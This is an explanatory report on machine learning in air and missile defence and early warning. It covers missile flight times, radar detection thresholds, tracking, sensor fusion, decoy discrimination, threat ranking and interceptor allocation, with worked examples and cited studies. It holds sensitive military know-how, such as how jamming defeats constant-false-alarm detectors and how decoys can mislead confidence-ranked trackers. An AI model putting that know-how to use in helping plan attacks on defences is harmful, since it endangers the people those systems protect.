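# AI in air and missile defence linked to early warning: claimed efficiency gains and risks

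## What do air and missile defence and early warning do, and how long do they have?

Air and missile defence means finding, identifying and shooting down incoming aircraft, drones and missiles. Early warning systems (satellites, radars and other sensors, with their command centres) report an attack before it arrives. Software has run parts of both for decades, under rules that engineers wrote in advance. Militaries are now adding machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples or simulated trials. They say it will speed up decisions, help them handle larger attacks and save crew and interceptors (the missiles, drones and other weapons fired at a threat). Critics reply that faster engagements leave people less time to catch a mistake, that crews may trust the machine too much, and that a false warning could start or widen a war. Much of this argument depends on how long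 a defender has to respond, which may be forty seconds or nine hours.

### One missile, from launch to interception

Suppose North Korea fires an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at Boston. The flight covers about 11,000 km and takes about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists. During the boost phase, the first three to five minutes, the engines burn and the exhaust plume shines brightly in infrared. US satellites look for such plumes by imaging the whole Earth every ten seconds, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a profile of the programme by the think tank CSIS. Buckley Space Force Base's fact sheet, *Space Based Infrared System*, describes two sensors on each high-altitude satellite, one that sweeps the Earth continuously and one that points at chosen areas and returns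 to them quickly. Onboard processors pick out likely events and send them to the ground with the raw data. A crew there uses software to help judge whether the heat source is a missile. The report then goes to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

Satellites of this type can follow a missile only while its engines produce a plume, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The CBO's Missile Defense* explained in 2000, so radars have to take over when the engines stop. The satellite report serves as a cue that gives the radar a small patch of sky to search, so it can concentrate its energy there. Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland measure the missile's position repeatedly, and software uses those measurements to build a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. Space has no air to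 slow the warhead, so gravity alone determines its path for the next 20 to 30 minutes. A good track therefore also gives a point where an interceptor could meet the warhead.

Identifying the object is harder. With an aircraft, the defender can start with identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, though silence does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. With an ICBM, the defender must tell the warhead from decoys and debris, a task called discrimination. The lack of air in space makes the warhead's path predictable, but it also lets a balloon of thin plastic film fly alongside the warhead at the same speed.

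The next step is choosing which interceptors to fire at which objects, which engineers call weapon-target assignment. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, the US system's fire-control software merges data from sensors around the world and shows the crew which interceptors are ready. Poor discrimination uses up interceptors quickly, because the American Physical Society expects the crew to fire four or five at each object that might be the warhead. The United States has 44 interceptors, so it would run out after eight to eleven objects.

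Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, 1.4 metres long, that destroys its target by ramming it. The vehicle's infrared sensor detects the warhead and the objects travelling with it only about a minute before impact, as points of light, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Afterwards, a radar and a set of flash detectors on satellites check the result. The detectors might distinguish a destroyed warhead from a burst balloon, but the physicists are less sure that they could distinguish it from a piece of the rocket. A defender who can confirm a hit can save the next interceptor, but the US system has never tested firing, checking the result and then deciding whether to fire again. Its interceptors have destroyed the target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, under scripted conditions.

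The engagement cycle is the whole sequence from first detection to checking the result. US military doctrine splits it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, modelled it by taking the time an incoming threat allows and dividing it among the steps. An early delay therefore leaves less time for the later steps. Thakur (2026), in *Why Missile Defence Now Depends On Resilient Sensors And Command Networks*, adds that failure at one stage can cancel strength at another, since even the best interceptor is useless without a track.

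The time for any single decision is also shorter than forty minutes. To hit the same missile while its engines were still burning, a defender would need interceptors within about 500 km of the meeting point and would have to fire less than a minute after detection. At the end of the flight, the warhead spends less than a minute in the atmosphere before it reaches its target.

### How the threats differ

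In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel from about 1,200 km away with more than 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. Krzyzaniak (2024), in *Iran's Missile Attack Against Israel*, estimated flight times of more than seven hours for the drones, at least an hour and a half for the cruise missiles and under 15 minutes for the ballistic missiles. Iran seems to have staggered the launches so that they would all arrive at about the same time. USIP's *Iran's Missile Assault on Israel* gives slightly different times for the same route, with up to nine hours for drones, about two hours for cruise missiles and 12 minutes for ballistic missiles.

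Ballistic missiles coast along an arc after a short burn, and the United States sorts them by range. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, lists the classes: short-range up to 1,000 km, medium-range to 3,000 km, intermediate-range to 5,500 km and intercontinental beyond that. For the shortest flights a textbook formula is close enough. A rocket that leaves the ground at 45 degrees and meets no air resistance stays up for about

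T = √(2R/g),

where R is the distance to the target and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. From 7 km away that gives about 40 seconds, from 70 km two minutes, and from 300 km four minutes. The first two distances mark the reach of the home-made rockets that Israel first built its Iron Dome system to stop. For the 1,200 km from Iran the formula gives a little over eight minutes, which is too short, because it leaves out the engine burn and the curve of the Earth.

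| Threat | Speed | Path | Visibility | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven attack drone | About 180 km/h | Low, can turn | Ground radar picks it up late | 7 to 9 hours, Iran to Israel |
| Cruise missile | About 735 km/h | Close to the ground, can turn | Ground radar picks it up late | 1.5 to 2 hours, Iran to Israel |
| Short-range rocket or missile | About 1 km/s for small rockets | Arc | Radar picks it up as it climbs | 40 seconds over 7 km, 4 minutes over 300 km |
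| Regional ballistic missile | About 3 km/s | High arc | Satellites detect the launch, then radar the climb | 10 to 15 minutes, Iran to Israel |
| ICBM | More than 7 km/s | Arc through space | Satellites detect the launch, then radar the climb | About 40 minutes, North Korea to Boston |
| Hypersonic missile | More than five times the speed of sound | Mostly inside the atmosphere, can turn | Satellites can detect a rocket booster; radar picks the weapon up later than a ballistic missile | 15 to 30 minutes over thousands of km |

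A missile's long flight time can mislead, because a crew can only start responding once the missile is detected. Radar works roughly along a line of sight, so the Earth's curve hides low, distant targets. Breaking Defense's *Costs of cruise missile defense may top benefits, suggests CBO* (2021) reports that the US Congressional Budget Office concluded that radar range matters most in cruise missile defence and depends mainly on the radar's height. By a standard approximation, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect a target is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. If a cruise missile flies 100 metres up at 735 km/h, a radar on a 700-foot tower could detect it about 100 km away, eight minutes before it arrives. A radar aircraft at 30,000 feet could detect it about 435 km away, which leaves 35 minutes.

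The crew spends some of those minutes confirming that the target is a missile. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* points out that in the United States the crew would have to distinguish the missile from the many civilian aircraft in the sky, and that any delay in doing so could defeat even an advanced command system.

Sayler's *Hypersonic Weapons* divides these weapons into glide vehicles, which a rocket lifts and releases, and hypersonic cruise missiles, whose engines run during flight. Their main advantage over ballistic missiles is their flight path rather than their speed. A glide vehicle travels no faster than a ballistic warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* states that hypersonic missiles fly beneath the altitude where midcourse defences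 usually work and can turn unpredictably near the target. Defenders therefore cannot determine the point of impact from a missile's track. Popular Science's *Why it’s so hard to defend against cruise missiles* notes that they also stay below a distant radar's horizon for longer, whereas a ballistic missile climbs into view early. Speed is also an advantage against ships, for which the usual threat is the slower cruise missile. According to the Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025), a traditional cruise missile fired from several hundred miles away takes up to an hour to arrive, while a hypersonic one takes ten minutes or less.

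### What integration adds

No single sensor covers all of these threats, so militaries connect several. In the loosest form of integration, one sensor cues another. Army Technology's *Joint all domain operations and the future of missile defence* describes the usual arrangement, in which an aircraft detects a target and passes the data through a command centre to a battery on the ground, which then searches for the target itself. This takes time and depends on people relaying information. Sensor fusion integrates sensors more closely by combining their reports into one set of tracks, so that a missile followed by two radars appears on the screen as one missile.

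The tightest link lets a launcher fire using data from a distant radar. Fox News' *We don't have enough air and missile defense weapons, Pentagon says* reported in 2018 that the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System links separate radars to the fire control of two interceptor systems, Patriot and the longer-range THAAD. A battery could then shoot at a low-flying missile that its own radar cannot yet detect. This requires far more accurate data than cueing, because the data must bring the interceptor close enough to home in on the missile, while a cue only has to point a radar at the right patch of sky. If a track of a missile moving at 3 km/s arrives one second late and nobody corrects for the delay, the position is wrong by 3 km.

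Heath Collins, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that dispersed sensors and varied weapons let a defence engage a missile at several points in its flight. Golden Dome, the planned US homeland defence, is based on the same idea. Its programme manager's priority is a single command network that links existing systems, according to Vergun's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* (2026).

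A network also gives an enemy more to attack. Suorsa recounts in *The Role of Airborne Early Warning & Control Platforms* that Iranian missiles and drones damaged or destroyed many ground-based early warning radars during the 2026 war with Iran, and that one strike destroyed a US radar aircraft at a base in Saudi Arabia. A well-connected defence might survive such losses by drawing on its other sensors. But Thakur warns that forces can stay connected and still be paralysed if nobody has settled whose track takes precedence when two conflict, or who may order a shot when headquarters loses its connection.

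### Three uses of one warning

The satellite report that starts an engagement is also used to warn civilians. Fabian (2025) reports in *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* that when Iran launched two ballistic missiles at Israel just after the ceasefire of June 2025, sirens sounded in the north and Israeli defences shot both missiles down.

Civilians need to know roughly where a missile will land, with enough time to reach shelter. The Times of Israel's *All 14 people killed were not in bomb shelters* illustrates the value of that time, although a count of deaths alone does not show how many people the sirens saved. A false alarm to civilians causes a frightening night and, if false alarms are frequent, makes the public less willing to obey the next one.

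Cueing interceptors requires more precision, within seconds. Aviation Week's *An Exclusive Look At Sbirs And Its Capabilities* confirms that US forces use the infrared satellites to cue both radars and interceptors. A false alarm can bring down a friendly aircraft or waste an interceptor, and those that guard the United States against ICBMs cost about $70 million each.

The third use is to inform leaders who might retaliate. EOmag's *Lockheed Martin-built Infrared Surveillance Satellite Launched* (2013), which carries the manufacturer's own text, lists the US president and defence secretary among those who receive the satellites' warnings. An error is far more serious for a nuclear power, especially if it plans for launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles before the reported attack lands.

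The software's detection threshold should depend on how the warning will be used. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A setting that suits sirens could be reckless for a decision to retaliate, even if both rely on the same satellite data.

### Fixed rules, machine learning and the person at the console

The kill vehicle in the Boston example is an example of fixed-rule automation. Its computer compares the infrared picture with information that engineers loaded beforehand about how the warhead should look. The American Physical Society notes that in flight tests with decoys, the testers made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use that difference. The rule works as long as the engineers correctly predicted what the enemy would send.

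With machine learning, engineers use labelled examples instead of writing the rule themselves. They give the program many recorded or simulated examples, each with a label such as "warhead" or "decoy", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The trained program can use combinations of features that no engineer thought of, but it can also misclassify objects unlike its examples, and engineers may struggle to find out why. The physicists expect a defender to have little detailed knowledge of an enemy's decoys in advance. This is a problem for both methods, because engineers need that knowledge to write a good rule or to create realistic training examples.

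The type of software a system uses does not determine who controls firing. In semi-automatic mode, the system selects and ranks targets, but a person must order it to fire. In automatic mode, it fires when set conditions are met unless a person stops it. Military writers often call the first mode "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Simple fixed rules can run a weapon in automatic mode, while a complex learned model may only label tracks for a crew that makes every decision.

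Interest in AI has grown with the size and variety of attacks. On 13 and 14 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*. Smaller raids can also be hard to handle when they mix weapons. UNN's *Russian Federation attacked Ukraine with ballistic missiles; 87 of 113 drones neutralized* (2026), which relies on Ukrainian air force figures, describes a night attack that combined ballistic missiles with 113 drones, of which 76 were jet-powered and others were decoys. A crew facing that mixture has to tell fast threats from slow ones and pick out the decoys while deciding which targets to use scarce interceptors on. War on the Rocks' *The New Era of Air and Missile Defense* argues that attackers combine weapons to overwhelm defenders' ability to make such decisions. Its author discloses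 working for Northrop Grumman, which builds the Army's battle command system.

In September 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for software that fuses video, radar, satellite images and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The software would be used with a person in the loop, on the loop or in automated workflows. The Pentagon wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. In five seconds a propeller-driven drone covers about 250 metres, and a regional ballistic missile about 15 km.

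## How does AI detect, track and identify what is coming?

A radar receives echoes from missiles, but also unwanted echoes, called clutter, from waves, rain, birds and hills. The software has to pick out the few echoes that come from real targets, join them into tracks, combine the tracks from several sensors and identify each object. Statistical methods, some of them from the 1970s and 1980s, can do much of this. Researchers are now replacing or supplementing them with learned models, which often do better in published tests. But most of those tests use simulated targets, and two of the better tests use data from the same stretch of Chinese coast.

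### Picking a signal out of clutter

A conventional radar starts with a matched filter, which compares the incoming signal with a copy of the pulse that the radar sent out. The radar divides distance into short steps, or cells, and for each cell it has to decide whether the match is strong enough to count as a detection. A fixed threshold would fail as soon as the sea got rougher, so the usual method compares each cell with its neighbours. It averages the echo power in, say, 20 nearby cells, multiplies the average by a factor and reports a detection if the cell exceeds the result. Engineers call this a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector, because the threshold rises and falls with the clutter while the share of false alarms stays about the same. The factor is

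α = R(P^(−1/R) − 1),

where R is the number of neighbouring cells and P is the false-alarm rate that the engineers choose.

Suppose a radar checks 100,000 cells, of which 100 contain a real target. The targets' echoes fluctuate, but on average they are 20 times as strong as the clutter. With 20 neighbouring cells, the textbook formulas give these counts:

| Chosen false-alarm rate | Threshold, as a multiple of the local average | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms |
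|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 78 | 22 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.7 | 58 | 42 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from the highest setting to the lowest finds 20 more targets but adds almost 1,000 false alarms. Any detector can be made more sensitive this way, so a claim of higher sensitivity means little without the false-alarm rate. In September 2025 the US Space Force accepted new software for processing missile warnings at Buckley Space Force Base. Its maker, SciTec, credits machine learning with "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system" (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). The announcement gives no false-alarm figures.

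A CFAR detector has particular trouble with swarms because the neighbouring cells may contain other drones, which raise the average and hide the drone in the middle. Bauw (2026), in *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles*, replaced both the matched filter and the CFAR step with a small neural network that processes the whole received signal at once. In simulated signals with up to 119 targets each, the network at first detected 12.6% of targets, against 14.7% for the older method. After Bauw added training examples with slightly distorted pulses, with no targets and with misleading echoes, the network detected 17.6%, with about a hundredth of the older method's false alarms. The detection rates are low because Bauw made the test deliberately hard. The older method still found more of the weakest echoes, 12.2% against 7.5%. The network's stricter threshold may partly explain this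 gap, since the network also raised far fewer false alarms on those echoes.

Another approach is to learn what clutter looks like and report anything that differs from it. This suits radar because empty sea is much easier to record than a hostile missile. Bai, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter*, trained a network to reproduce recordings of clutter, so that a poor reproduction suggests a target. They set the detection threshold so that 1% of clutter samples would exceed it. Then they inserted synthetic targets into a real recording from Yantai, on the coast of Shandong, with 5,000 trials at each target strength. The network detected more targets than two kinds of matched filter did, and its false-alarm rate stayed near 1%. But going by the timestamps in the file names, the test recording began only 22 seconds after the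 training one, so the sea had little time to change.

### Joining detections into tracks

A low threshold is more tolerable when the radar looks repeatedly. In the example above, the radar could count an echo as a target only if it appeared in at least two looks out of three. If chance alone caused the false alarms, and the targets stayed in their cells, the radar would find 76 targets instead of 68 at the middle threshold, and the false alarms would fall from 100 to less than one. However, Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* that a spurious echo can persist over several scans of the sea and start a false track.

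A tracker repeatedly predicts where each object should be, searches for a detection near that point, and corrects its estimate, giving more weight to the prediction or the measurement, whichever is less uncertain. If a missile moves at 3 km/s and the radar measures it once a second, the tracker searches about 3 km further along its path each time.

Tracking becomes difficult when several objects fly close together, because the software must decide which detection belongs to which track. With ten tracks and ten detections, there are more than 234 million ways to pair them if any detection could be a false alarm and any track could have been missed. Older methods avoid checking them all. *State Estimation* (2026) describes one, joint probabilistic data association, which updates each track with a weighted average of all the detections that could plausibly belong to it. Another, multiple hypothesis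 tracking, keeps several rival pairings and drops the unlikely ones as more detections arrive.

In *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking*, Liu and Dai (2026) kept the physical prediction step and trained a network to do the pairing. They compared it with three statistical trackers on simulated scenes of up to 16 objects, with an average of 5 to 15 false detections per frame. On an error score that combines position errors with penalties for missed and false objects, the network averaged 0.88 and the best statistical tracker 1.07. The network was also faster, at 31 milliseconds per frame against 81. A new frame arrived every 100 milliseconds, so one of the statistical trackers, which needed 1.6 seconds per frame, could not have kept up.

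The comparison was fair to the older methods in one respect, because Liu and Dai gave them the simulator's true settings for clutter and missed detections, which a real crew would have to estimate. But the network had trained on scenes from the same simulator, so the test contained nothing unlike its training data.

A designer can also use a learned model for only one step. Sweeney and colleagues, who include a researcher from Australia's defence science agency, fed detections from a neural network into a statistical tracker. They set the network's detection threshold low and relied on the tracker to discard false detections. In simulated images from an airborne radar, this worked better than a CFAR detector with the same tracker at all three target strengths tested. However, the three simulated targets stayed well apart, so the test did not include the hardest cases of matching detections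 to tracks. The design also starts a track sooner when a detection has a higher confidence score, even if the detection is false.

### Combining sensors

Statistical fusion weights each sensor by its accuracy. If one radar's typical error is 100 metres and another's is 50, the second gets four times the weight, and the combined error is about 45 metres, assuming the two radars' errors are independent. The method suits positions and speeds, but it offers no obvious way to combine a radar track with a video or a written intelligence report.

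The Pentagon wants AI to make that kind of connection. The September 2026 request for fusion software came from its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, says existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects and to keep their models of threats current. Besides the limit of five seconds, and preferably two, it specifies that the software should normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. DIU will favour bidders who can prove that their software stays under two seconds during a burst. This is a sensible test because a mass attack could produce such a burst.

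Along with the confidence scores, DIU wants an explanation of the reasoning and a record of the data behind each result. If the alerts go straight into automated command software, that software may act on the score before anyone reads the explanation.

The evidence that AI fusion cuts false alarms can be weak. Rahman (2025), in *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence*, argues that AI can cut them by checking radar tracks against infrared signals. Rahman describes a simulation and concludes that AI systems beat traditional ones on false alarms, detection time and interceptions. But the simulation's error rates were assumed, not measured. The AI system has a false-positive rate of 0.5, against 0.15 for the traditional system, and a false-negative rate of 0.2, against 0.1. These inputs make the AI system worse on both kinds of error, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion.

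### Identifying the object

Simple rules can identify many objects. An object moving at 3 km/s is not an airliner, and one that gives a valid IFF reply is probably friendly. Low, slow objects such as drones are harder to identify. Tom Karako, who directs the missile defence project at CSIS, argues in Breaking Defense's *Iran’s targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a ‘big freaking deal’* that drones are fairly easy to destroy once a defender has found and classified them.

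Learned classifiers can use more detailed measurements, such as the high-resolution range profile, which shows an object's echoes by distance along the radar's line of sight. An aircraft's nose, engines and tail may each produce a peak. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) explains that these profiles are small enough to process in real time. They vary widely because the peaks shift as the object turns and rain can distort the signal. A classifier therefore needs examples from many angles and conditions, and researchers use generative models to produce artificial ones. The paper proposes common measures for judging these artificial profiles, because until now each group has used its own classifier and nobody could compare the results.

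Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested how well eight deep learning radar detectors work when conditions change. They used 71 radar recordings, each about a minute long, made off Yantai over three days as the sea went from fairly calm to rough. The objects to detect were passing cargo ships, two steel buoys and a simulated target. The team trained each detector on a single recording and tested it on the other 70.

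In many of the new conditions, the detectors stayed confident while making mistakes. If a detector's confidence were accurate, an average confidence of 90% would mean an error rate of about 10%. Zang and colleagues found that error rates estimated this way differed from the true rates by 32 percentage points on average, giving equal weight to conditions with low and high error rates. When the detectors also had to name the type of object, the gap grew to 38 points. The estimates were least accurate where the detectors performed worst, and there they were too low. This is a serious problem for the confidence-scored alerts that DIU wants, since a crew would rely on the scores most in unfamiliar conditions.

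### Telling warheads from decoys

A decoy balloon and a warhead follow the same path in space, so the defender has to look for other differences. The two may reflect radar differently, cool at different rates or wobble in different ways. A fixed rule checks for the differences that engineers expected, while a learned model could also use combinations of them, such as a change in brightness that occurs with a particular wobble.

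A classifier that tells warheads from decoys could save many interceptors. Suppose a warhead travels with nine balloons and the crew fires four interceptors at each suspicious object. If the crew couldn't tell them apart, it would need 40 of the 44 US interceptors. If a classifier correctly ruled out six balloons, the crew would need only 16. If the classifier also mistakenly ruled out the warhead, the crew would fire 12 interceptors at balloons and none at the warhead.

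In February 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit asked industry for satellite or interceptor sensors that could help to tell decoys from missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. The unit plans a demonstration in orbit within two years. Good training data may be harder to obtain than good sensors. A model trained on the US flight tests could learn to spot the unusually bright or dim decoys used in those tests and little else. An attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. If the sensors cannot detect any difference between that balloon and an empty one, training cannot teach the model to tell them apart.

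### Why good test results may not carry over

Real attacks are rare, and most of what a radar records is harmless. Even after an attack, someone has to establish what each echo was. Zang and colleagues explain that this takes manual checks, other sources or later analysis. Methods that need less labelling work may help a little, although they do not supply more attacks to label. *Radar Intelligent Detection with Coarse-Grained Labels* (2026) describes a detector whose training did not require a label for every cell. It found more targets in sea clutter than four versions of CFAR, and the weakest targets were the only ones on which it lagged behind a detector trained with full labels.

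Engineers fill the gap with simulations, but a small error in a simulation can greatly reduce detection. Bauw trained a network on pulses with either the full bandwidth or 96% of it. When the test pulses had 98%, between the two training values, the network's detection rate fell from 29% to 7%. The rate for the older method, which has a fixed design, also fell, from 26% to 4%. Bauw adds that an enemy could distort echoes on purpose, for instance by surrounding an aircraft with plasma.

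Many classifiers, including those that Zang and colleagues tested, divide 100% of the probability among a fixed list of target types, so a new weapon that is not on the list still gets one of the existing labels, perhaps with high confidence. AI systems could learn to handle new threats as data comes in, as Rahman argues they will, but they would need correct labels for the new weapon and might not get them until after the first attack.

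Jamming can cause missed detections without causing false alarms. Suppose the radar in the table is set to a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a jammer makes the background ten times stronger. The CFAR threshold would rise with the background, so false alarms would not increase, but the radar would detect only about 8 of the 100 targets instead of 68. A crew that watched only the list of detections might think that most of the targets had gone.

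An attacker can also target the later steps. Thakur lists several ways, such as feeding ambiguous data to the sensors, overloading the processing or manipulating the system's confidence in a track. If the software starts tracks or ranks threats by confidence, decoys that score highly could draw attention away from the real missiles. Rahman, who is optimistic about AI, accepts that decoys and jamming will remain serious problems and expects both techniques to improve along with the defences.

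### What Iran's strikes on radars took away

The simplest way to defeat a sensor is to destroy it. In the 2026 war, Iran struck radars across the Middle East in response to the US and Israeli air campaign. One, at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, was an AN/TPY-2, a mobile radar that gives THAAD batteries precise tracks. A US official confirmed the loss, according to ARY News' *Iran destroys $300M US missile defence radar in Jordan*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg and CNN. Early reports had said both known strikes in Jordan were intercepted.

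Iran also damaged an AN/FPS-132, a large fixed early-warning radar in Qatar. Photographs that emerged in April suggest more damage than the satellite images did, although The Aviationist (2026) cautions that they do not show the full extent. Accounts of the total damage differ. ABC News (2026) reports damage to several TPY-2 radars and attacks on radar systems in at least seven countries, while TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* counts one TPY-2 as apparently destroyed. TWZ adds that cheap long-range drones may be the biggest threat to radars that can track missiles in space.

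Losing one TPY-2 radar leaves a defence only "partially blinded", an expert named Alberque told ABC News, because the remaining radars can share data and still cue weapons fairly well. In the fusion example, if the more accurate of the two radars is destroyed, the error rises from 45 metres back to 100. That may be accurate enough to cue weapons, but not to guide an interceptor. The network may also lose warning time or coverage of low-flying targets if no other radar has the same view. A replacement would probably have to come from another region and would take time to arrive, according to an expert in a CNN report carried by ABC17 News.

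Even so, the defences kept working. Karako says that they stopped most of the ballistic missiles and that most of what got through was drones and cruise missiles. He blames this on years of neglect of short-range air defence, so the drones and missiles that got through are not clear evidence of how much losing the radars weakened the defences.

A learned fusion model would also have difficulty if engineers trained it with every radar working and one was then lost, because it would never have processed that pattern of inputs. Engineers can prepare it for this by switching off sensors at random during training. They would also need to test it with the best sensor missing, since an enemy has most reason to attack that one.

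### How a wrong label spreads, and what can limit it

When sensors share tracks, one sensor's mistake can look like agreement between several. Suppose the IFF equipment on a friendly aircraft fails, and a radar's classifier labels the aircraft a cruise missile with 90% confidence. The radar shares its track with a second station, which can barely detect the object, so it copies the label and sends the track back. If the fusion software starts from even odds and treats the two labels as independent, it multiplies 9 to 1 by 9 to 1 and gets odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%, although only one radar produced any evidence. Crews have shot down aircraft after acting on wrong identifications, and a false consensus would make such a mistake harder to question.

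With the record of sources that DIU asks for, the software could find that both labels came from the same radar and count them once. Using different kinds of sensors helps more. Two detectors with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes, as Zang and colleagues point out, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A decoy that fools a radar may not fool an infrared sensor, which measures heat instead of reflected radio waves.

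Retraining can correct a model when conditions change, but if the new training labels come from the model's own wrong guesses, the errors build up. Zang and colleagues therefore recommend checking performance first and retraining only when it has dropped. Their method compares the overall mix of a detector's outputs with the mix of targets and clutter in its training data. It estimated the error rate to within about 2 percentage points, while an estimate based on average confidence was off by 32. For the five-class task, the two estimates were off by 6 and 38 points.

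That is a big improvement, but the method has two limits that matter for air defence. A mass raid changes the real mix of targets and clutter, so the method could wrongly indicate that the detector is failing. It also estimates an error rate only for a whole batch of data, so a crew cannot use it to tell whether a particular track is wrong.

The software needs to be able to label an individual track "unknown", but a crew can use that label only if there is time to check the track. There may be enough time when a tower radar detects a cruise missile eight minutes away, but a rocket fired from 7 km away is in flight for only about 40 seconds.

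## How does AI choose which interceptor to fire at which target?

Once the software has labelled the tracks, it must rank the threats by danger and divide the interceptors among them. Mathematicians and military planners have worked on dividing weapons among targets since the 1950s, and most of their methods involve no machine learning. Ordinary optimisation can now solve the basic problem for thousands of threats. Machine learning may help more when a defender fires several times and adjusts after each shot. However, the evidence for this comes from simulations, and the clearest gain is over a poor hand-written rule.

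### Ranking the threats

Software that ranks threats can combine several factors instead of going by arrival time alone, because the first arrival may be a decoy. Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, use six: range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, lethality and intent. Experts compare the factors in pairs, 15 in all, and judge, for example, that lethality matters five times as much as range. The software turns these judgements into weights, then scores each threat by how close it comes to the most dangerous combination of factors. In an example with nine types of threat, a tactical ballistic missile ranked first and a radar aircraft last.

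The final ranking makes the choice of weights look more settled than it is. The experts' comparisons give intent a weight of 0.15 and angle of attack 0.11, but the example uses less than 0.01 for intent and 0.38 for angle of attack. A lone fighter, which the paper's rules rate as a high threat, ranks eighth of nine. Sahni and Das report satisfactory results on test data but give no error rate. It is also hard to know what a correct ranking would be. No sensor measures intent, so someone has to infer it from the object's type and behaviour.

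A ranking also doesn't show how many interceptors to fire at each threat. If the crew fires all its interceptors at the highest-ranked threats, the other threats get through.

### Dividing the interceptors

Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out the standard form of weapon-target assignment. The defender chooses how many interceptors to fire at each threat so as to minimise

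Σᵢ vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every j.

Here i stands for a threat and j for a type of interceptor. The other symbols mean:

- vᵢ is the value at risk if threat i gets through.
- pᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor of type j destroys threat i.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of interceptors of type j that the defender fires at threat i.
- Dⱼ is the number of interceptors of type j that the defender has.

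The sign Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together". The product is the probability that every interceptor fired at threat i misses, so the sum is the average damage the defender should expect.

Take three identical interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success. Threat A endangers something worth 10 and threat B something worth 4.

| Fired at A | Fired at B | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
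|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 4.00 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.36 | 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.11 | 10.11 |

The best plan is to fire two interceptors at A and one at B. The first interceptor at A cuts the expected loss by 7, but the second cuts it by only 2.1, because it matters only if the first misses. The first interceptor at B cuts the loss by 2.8, so B should get one before A gets a second.

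Some fast methods ignore this effect. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) explain in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* that these methods give each pairing of interceptor and threat a fixed score, regardless of what else the defender fires at the same threat. In the example, each interceptor sent at A would count as preventing a loss of 7. All three would then go to A, and the expected loss would be 4.27 instead of 2.1. A designer can avoid this by requiring at least one interceptor per threat whenever there are enough interceptors.

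### Exact answers and quick rules

A computer can easily check four plans, but with 20 different interceptors and 20 threats there are about 10²⁶, and checking a billion a second would take more than three billion years. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, so in practice nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some cases are easier. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) gives a method for getting as close to the best answer as the user wants, in reasonable time, as long as the number of targets stays fixed.

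Exact methods save time by proving that whole groups of plans cannot contain the best one. Reformulating the problem also helps. Norkin uses logarithms to turn the multiplied miss probabilities into a sum, then approximates the remaining curve with short straight lines so that standard software can solve the problem. Using more lines makes the answer more accurate.

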